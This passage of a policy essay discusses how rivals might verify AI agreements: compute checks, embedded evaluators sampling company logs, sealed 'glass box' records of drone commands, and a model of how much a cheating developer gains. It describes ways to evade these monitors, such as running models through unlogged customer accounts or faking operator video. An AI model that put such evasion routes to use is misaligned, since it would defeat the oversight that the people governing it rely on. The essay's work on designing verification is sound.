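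| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Outsiders can't easily confirm the findings | In use for other treaties |

Several weak layers can add up to a fairly strong check. Suppose each of the three that rely on people has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation within a year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent, and six such layers would raise it to 88 per cent. But a government that frightens its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the true figures would be lower.

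Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

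Even a perfect account of computing power would not show who makes the decisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for danger, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a more direct test. This proxy helps enforce a limit on the size of new models. It doesn't help much with a waiting period before a new model can be used for research, because the same chips may lawfully run that model for customers in the meantime.

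### Checking who does the research

Enforcing a waiting period requires someone who can see what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work there with roughly the access of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that begin while the company is using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face began during such internal use.

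Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed example so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can make the team remove certain sensitive findings.

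The older terms were much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR, using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research best shows what evaluators can see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR examined data on the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI usage, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to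 internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The public saw much less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, again to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Readers still learned something that Anthropic had not told them. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then told the public that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning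 threshold. A rival that had read only Anthropic's public report would have been too confident that they had not.

METR was measuring how much AI helps, though, not certifying that Anthropic had stopped using it. To certify a withdrawal, evaluators would need logs of who used which model, when and for what. Suppose a company has promised to keep its newest model out of research, and 1 per cent of logged jobs break that promise. An evaluator who reads 300 randomly chosen jobs has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one forbidden job. If half of such jobs look innocent, the chance of recognising one falls to 78 per cent, which is still a serious deterrent.

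Evaluators who sample the log can't find a job that was never recorded in it. Researchers might use the new model through an ordinary customer account, or ask a partner company to run it for them. Evaluators could compare the log with the chips' electricity use to look for missing work, but work done through a customer account would pass that test. They would also have to check what customer accounts were being used for, which raises privacy questions.

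Two easier checks don't work well. One is to ask a company's staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. The other is to watch for suspiciously fast progress. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. With a range that wide, a rival could easily mistake a company that was secretly still delegating for one that had withdrawn and happened to progress quickly.

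Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to discuss verifying "pacing commitments", because companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. This objection is strong against promises to build only safe models, but weaker against a promise not to use a particular model for research before 1 March, because an evaluator could check that without knowing whether the model is safe.

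Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study but accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm that will also supply evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Nobody has set standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

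The arrangement is more useful for matched withdrawal if the same evaluator works at several rivals. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that, for an earlier study, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. If METR had employee-like access to all four, it could tell each company whether the others had kept to a waiting period without revealing anything else. A Chinese developer would have much less reason to believe an American non-profit, so an agreement between states would need evaluators whom both governments had chosen.

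### Proving that a person authorised an attack

An inspector who examines a drone before a battle can't learn whether it will wait for a person. Armies would hardly let a foreigner read its software, and even if they did, they could load a different version afterwards, as Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains. Altmann and Gubrud therefore propose to check human control after the attack:

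1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and every command. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device called a glass box, whose design is public, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered even one bit of the record. The device stores it with the time of the command.
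3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the records of some attacks, which they choose at random or because something looked suspicious. They compute the hashes again and see whether they match.

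The army reveals nothing useful during the fighting, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the command, but not that the record was true. Gubrud and Altmann conceded in 2013 that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Software can now generate a convincing video of an operator's hands, and an army might be able to feed one to the glass box while the weapon chose its own targets.

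A genuine command may also involve very little human judgment. An operator who approves each target within 20 seconds still leaves a record showing that a human approved every one. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could see from the record what was on the screen, but not whether anyone thought about it.

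The larger gap is that an army could fit glass boxes to the drones it declares and leave them off others. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, far more than inspectors could visit. Many of these drones destroy themselves on impact, so their own records have to reach the control station first. Jamming could block the transmission, leaving an honest army with the same kind of gaps in its records as one that cheats. Altmann acknowledges that weapons of this kind need separate rules, and that researchers still have to study systematically how an army might cheat.

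Battlefield evidence can fill part of the gap. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than a person could, or for swarms too large for the available operators. Investigators can also take apart crashed drones. A drone that can't receive commands almost certainly acted by itself, and one without a chip suited to AI probably did not. But a swarm may only be following a preprogrammed route, and military drones may encrypt or destroy their data.

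A case from Libya shows how inconclusive such evidence can be. A United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without an operator. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. A sealed record of each attack could have helped to establish whether an operator was involved.

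Checks after the event can discourage an army from routinely letting drones choose their targets, because each attack adds to the risk of being caught. They are useless for a system that may act only once, such as one that launches nuclear weapons automatically, because an audit would come too late. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons therefore still depends on intelligence gathering and trust.

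### How much a cheat can gain before anyone responds

Suppose two AI developers agree to keep AI agents out of their research, and one secretly starts using them again. Inspectors visit every month, and each visit has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the cheat. On average this takes two visits, or two months. The honest developer then needs another month to confirm the finding and put its own agents back to work. If the cheat's research runs at double speed, it does six months' work in those three months and gains three months on its rival. In general,

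gain = (speed − 1) × (months between inspections ÷ chance of detection + months to respond),

where speed is the cheat's pace as a multiple of the honest developer's.

The honest developer can absorb the loss if it began with a reserve lead, one kept for this purpose. The last column of the table gives the chance that a three-month lead leaves the developer level or ahead.

| What changes | Average gain, in months | Chance that a three-month lead is enough |
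|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 3 | 75% |
| Each inspection catches 90 per cent of cheats | 2.1 | 99% |
| Inspectors come twice a month | 2 | 94% |
| The response takes a week | 2.2 | 75% |
| Inspectors come every three months | 7 | None |
| The cheat works at 1.3 times normal speed | 0.9 | Over 99% |
| The cheat works at three times normal speed | 6 | None |

One cheat in four escapes the first two inspections and gains at least four months. Better detection makes such long escapes rare, so it helps more than the averages suggest. A faster response shortens every gain by three weeks, but a cheat that has escaped twice still gains more than three months.

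More frequent inspections help only if each one has an independent chance of catching a rival that is secretly still delegating to AI. If the rival has found a trick that fools inspectors every time, even daily visits won't expose it. Adding a different method, such as a whistleblower programme, would then be better than adding another visit.

The cheat's speed matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. The figure of double speed comes from METR, which estimates that Anthropic is working twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, a developer without that help would still work at 1.2 times the old pace, a cheat would be only 1.7 times as fast as its rival, and the average gain would be two months. But METR found no obvious bottleneck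 that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, so an inspection schedule that is adequate now might not remain adequate.

The month allowed for a response gives a developer time to check an accusation again before acting on it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival is cheating, and inspectors wrongly accuse an honest rival 5 per cent of the time. After an accusation, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 53 per cent, so a developer that reacted at once would end an agreement with an honest rival after almost half of accusations. During the month, the developer could also prepare its agents so that it can restart them on the day the second result arrives.

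### When imperfect verification is good enough

Verification can work without catching every violation. It has to make each side confident enough that the other will withdraw, which in the retail example at k = 2 means more than 50 per cent sure. It also has to keep the likely gain from a violation below what the violator would lose when the agreement collapsed. Three months' progress may not be worth a return to unrestricted racing, especially if the violator also faces a fine or loses access to chips.

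A reserve lead can make up for weak inspection, but only one side can have it. If the leader cheats, the follower falls further behind from the first day. The follower therefore has good reason to demand stricter inspection of the leader than it accepts for itself, and the leader may find this a fair exchange for an agreement that keeps it ahead.

Slow detection of cheating does less harm where the advantage of delegation doesn't compound, because a retailer that catches its rival cheating can switch its own agents back on. An army can do the same if it has kept its automatic air defences up to date and its crews in practice. It should worry less about how many months a cheat might go unnoticed than about whether a surprise attack could succeed on the first day. If one could, an inspection that finds the cheating only after the attack would be too late.

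### What inspection gives away

An evaluator who can read a company's research logs can also learn its methods, and a thief might find it easier to steal them from the evaluator than from the company. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security.

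States have more to lose, because a complete register of AI chips shows where the chips are, and a rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage. Governments also have good reason to suspect inspectors. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover among the United Nations weapons inspectors there.

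Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Letting inspectors see only what they need can ease it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could measure and X-ray certain containers that came out, but could not enter the factory. A government could similarly let inspectors count chips and read power meters without seeing any models. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, so that inspecting the infrastructure doesn't expose those sites.

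Another way, proposed by Harack and colleagues, is to use a data centre whose hardware and software both states have checked. A state would submit confidential records of what its chips had done, an agreed program would test them against the rules, and the other state would learn only whether they had passed. The data centre needs years of work because both states would have to be sure that it contained no hidden way to copy the records or falsify the result.

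Delaying inspections also protects secrets, but it suits weapons better than research. Altmann proposes that inspectors wait months to see the record of an attack, by which time the enemy can no longer use it. If AI developers insisted on a six-month delay before anyone read their logs, a developer that cheated would have another six months before anyone could catch it.

Inspection equipment may also give someone too much power. A chip that can report a violation may be able to shut itself down, and whoever controls that function could disable a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would also limit inspection to projects that use thousands of chips, which would exempt universities and small firms.

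### What could start now

Most of the methods that protect secrets best don't work yet, so for the next few years verification will depend largely on people who see more than the inspected side would like.

| What rivals want to check | Possible now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Satellite images, electricity data, site visits, whistleblowers and intelligence | Reliable records from chips, network taps and sensors, and a data centre that both sides trust |
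| Use of models in AI research | Evaluators inside companies who interview staff and sample logs | Common standards for access and for classifying work, and logs that a hostile state would believe |
| Human authorisation of attacks | Study of captured drones, and sealed records that an army keeps voluntarily | Glass boxes that resist cheating, and rules for drones that destroy themselves |

American companies could therefore begin to verify a waiting period among themselves, if they accepted evaluators with similar access and none was determined to cheat. The United States and China could not yet verify one with much confidence. If the five-year estimate is right, a crisis that made both governments want an agreement would probably come before the equipment was ready.

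The two AI powers don't need an agreement to begin work on verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system, and either country could run these alone. Altmann suggests that armies could seal records of their drone attacks before any treaty exists and give the hashes to a trusted intermediary. One of Altmann's models for joint trials is a project in which Britain and Norway rehearsed how inspectors might confirm the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without learning its design. The two AI powers could run a similar trial of power meters and network taps on a few hundred old chips with no secrets on them.
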